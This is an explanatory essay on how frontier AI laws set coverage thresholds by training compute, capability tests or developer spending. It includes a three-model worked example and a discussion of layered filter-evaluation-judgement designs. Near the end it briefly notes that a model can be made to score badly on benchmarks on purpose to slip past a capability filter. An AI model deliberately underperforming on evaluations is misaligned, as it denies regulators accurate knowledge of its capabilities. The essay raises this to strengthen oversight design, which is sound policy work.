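In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, a law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers would need to revise the figure less often.

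A developer-based law can also deal with dangers that don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or two models might be dangerous only in combination. The law could require a company to report on all its models at fixed intervals, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more critical of compute thresholds than Heim and Koessler are. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They also object to using a capability threshold to decide whether a law applies at all, because a company that has duties only when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one.

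*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against the usual developer-based thresholds. It notes that small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential and possibly risky models, that leading AI companies may have few employees, and that a rule based on company size could apply to a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending mostly addresses the objections about employees and other industries, but not the one about small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread far beyond the leading companies, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

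They are more confident that regulators could deal with evasion. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. Only five to ten American companies build the most advanced systems, so an attempt by one of them would be easy to notice.

Recent American proposals combine both approaches. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from a US advocacy group, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that starts from a similar compute threshold and adds duties as developers get larger, requiring the very largest to hire licensed independent verifiers.

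### Three models under three rules

Suppose, with invented spending figures, that a law should cover dangerous models and leave others alone. Three models exist:

- An older model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It was once among the best but is now weak, and it isn't dangerous. Its developer spends $300 million a year on AI.
- A start-up trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP by distilling a larger one. The result is strong enough to be dangerous. The start-up spends $50 million a year.
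- A leading company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it internally but hasn't released it. The model is dangerous, and the company spends $10 billion a year.

| Model | Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Capability test | Developer spends over $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, weak | Covered (false alarm) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distilled, dangerous | Not covered (miss) | Covered | Not covered (miss) |
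| Unreleased, dangerous | Covered | Covered, if the law requires early testing | Covered |
| Errors | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | None, or 1 miss | 1 miss |

Moving the compute threshold can't fix both of its errors. The harmless older model used more compute than the dangerous distilled one, so any threshold low enough to cover the distilled model also covers the older one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would exempt the older model but still not cover the distilled one.

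The capability test does best, but only because the example assumes that someone runs an accurate test on every model. A law that requires tests only before release would miss the frontier model, which its developer is already using internally. ARI's plan closes this gap by treating internal use as deployment.

The developer rule's result depends on who made the models. If the leading company had made all three, the rule would cover both dangerous models and raise a false alarm on the older one. The rule may also be worse in practice than it looks in the table, which counts both kinds of error as equally bad. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the compute line's errors add up to 20 units of harm and the developer rule's to 19.

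Neither way of combining compute and spending covers the distilled model. ARI's rule, which requires high values of both, covers only the frontier model. A law that applied above either the 10^25 threshold or the $1 billion threshold would cover the frontier model and the older one. Both metrics measure resources, and the start-up needed few of its own. To cover its model, the law needs a different kind of metric, such as what the model can do or how many people use it.

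### Conflicts that a law can ease

A regulator that can change a threshold quickly can keep it current, but companies are then less sure whether it will cover them. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that precise numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. California nevertheless chose predictability in SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations to the legislature. The original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets officials adjust its figures by rule.

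Part of this conflict is unavoidable, since no regulator can announce its response to a breakthrough before the breakthrough happens. A published schedule can deal with ordinary growth, so that only emergencies take companies by surprise. But if companies get time to prepare, training runs keep growing before the rules take effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, published in December 2026, would take effect only after 18 months. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs would be about ten times larger by then.

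Harmonisation conflicts with quick updates only if countries insist on the same threshold level, so they can largely avoid the conflict by sharing a metric and setting their own levels. The shared metric still needs careful definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two American states with the same compute figure might count a restarted training run differently, and one state would then regulate a model that the other exempts. ARI would let companies satisfy any equal or weaker state rule by complying with the federal one, while leaving states free to set stricter rules.

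The conflict between cautious margins and proportionate burdens is harder to avoid, because a lower threshold catches more dangerous models and more harmless ones. Heim and Koessler note that a threshold set below the most advanced models gives the largest margin of safety but is also most likely to burden developers unnecessarily. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports such a complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said that a 10^25 threshold in a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

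Sacks is right about the direction. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computing power AI chips deliver per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the $7 million training run of 2024 will cost less than $1 million by the end of 2030. "Most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration, because many start-ups build on other companies' models. A spending condition like ARI's would exempt most of the others, but also the start-up with the dangerous distilled model.

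Lawmakers can control how heavily a false alarm burdens a developer, even if they can't avoid false alarms. Heim and Koessler recommend a higher threshold for stricter requirements, and would accept heavier duties based on compute alone if those duties affected only a few well-resourced companies. California's legislators also raised the revenue condition for SB 53's heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

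Outside checks can expose trade secrets, but this conflict leaves more room for compromise. Heim and Koessler worry that publishing test results could reveal a company's technical progress and intensify competition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues, however, that AI companies' disclosure practices are still so immature that they could be more open without giving up much secrecy. A company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can share sensitive information with the government in confidence if the government keeps it secure. ARI proposes confidential quarterly reports on how far companies have automated AI research, with a public summary each year.

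This is persuasive for the easy disclosures, but the conflict will return once companies have made them. Confidential reports also help the regulator more than they help the public. The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside companies. They could see much more than an outside auditor usually does, but every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

### Layered designs

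A law can reduce the conflict between verification and justification by using several thresholds in sequence. Heim and Koessler compare their compute filter, followed by capability tests, with US environmental regulation, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a thorough risk assessment only if it does. Extending the sequence to a judgement about risk gives three layers:

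- A cheap filter, such as training compute, selects models for testing. It mainly serves verifiability and enforceability, because a company can calculate the figure early and a regulator can check it.
- An evaluation then measures what those models can do. It mainly serves justification, because test results are better evidence of danger than compute is. If countries share the tests, it also serves harmonisation.
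- Officials finally judge the risk, using the test results together with evidence about attackers, safeguards and society's defences. This layer allows for uncertainty, because they can consider a range of estimates and choose precautions that they can later withdraw.

Future-proofing depends on using the results from one layer to adjust another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability evaluations to recalibrate the compute threshold over time. It argues against making evaluations the main trigger for pausing development, because they can miss unknown kinds of failure.

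The sequence also weakens the incentive that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. Because compute determines whether a company must test its model, the company can't escape the duty by not looking for dangerous capabilities. It could still test carelessly, so the law also needs testing standards or independent evaluators.

In the three-model example, the filter sends the older model and the frontier model to evaluators, but not the distilled model. The older model does badly on the dangerous tasks and loses its extra duties. The frontier model's test results lead officials to require safeguards.

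### What the filter misses

Later layers can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses, because they never test the models it misses. In the earlier example of a compute threshold with 5,000 models below it, the filter missed 2 of the 12 dangerous models, so only 10 reached the evaluators. If evaluators recognise 90% of the dangerous models they test, they find 9, and a perfect test would find only one more.

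A regulator that tests only models above the threshold wouldn't notice if the threshold were too high, so it has to test some models below it too.

Random checks would help little, because a regulator that tested 100 of the 5,000 models below the compute threshold would have only about a 4% chance of including at least one of the two dangerous ones. A second filter based on something other than resources would probably do better. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A regulator could evaluate any model that meets this definition or exceeds the compute threshold. This would cover the distilled model, and public benchmark scores are easy to collect.

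This filter can also miss dangerous models, because a developer can make a model score badly on purpose, and a model with unremarkable general abilities may still be dangerous in one field. Incident reports and user numbers could reveal some of these models, though often only after release.

The objection may also become stronger with time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra compute brings diminishing returns, so cheap models could come close to the most advanced ones. If so, limits on total compute may not stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Beyond Training* reports that none of the legal regimes it reviewed attaches duties to the compute a model uses when answering.

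These arguments are decisive against a layered design that applies only to large training runs. They are much weaker against a design like the EU's, which has several filters and lets regulators designate individual models. But if thousands of small models became dangerous, evaluators couldn't test them all, and lawmakers would have to rely more on other measures, such as the heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

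### Minimum conditions

A very high score on one of the six criteria does not always make up for a low score on another. For example, a law that applied to every model whose training began on a Tuesday would be easy to verify, enforce and copy abroad, but it would be useless because the day training begins has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is.

Verification and enforcement are also necessary to some degree. Suppose a threshold covers 80% of dangerous models, outsiders can confirm that 90% of those models cross it, and the regulator can make the company comply in 90% of the confirmed cases. The law then works for about 65% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If any of these figures is zero, the result is zero. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a cautionary example from New York, where an earlier AI rule let companies decide whether it applied to them. The result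 was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent company was exempt or breaking the law.

The calculation doesn't fully account for justification. A threshold set without stated reasons could cover the right models by luck, but nobody would know that it did, and companies would have duties that no one had justified.

Harmonisation can't be a minimum condition, since the first country to regulate has nothing to harmonise with. Future-proofing isn't one either, because a threshold that will be out of date in two years can still be useful until then, especially if the law expires or requires a review. ARI's whole plan, for example, would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

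Whether a threshold must allow for uncertainty depends on the harm. A compute filter that ignores a 30% measurement error still selects roughly the right models. But a regulator who ignores the uncertainty in an estimate of catastrophic risk could permit irreversible harm, so lawmakers should treat allowing for uncertainty as a minimum condition for that kind of decision.

Thresholds with more serious legal consequences must also meet a higher minimum standard. A threshold that bans a model needs better justification and more reliable verification than one that only requires a notification.
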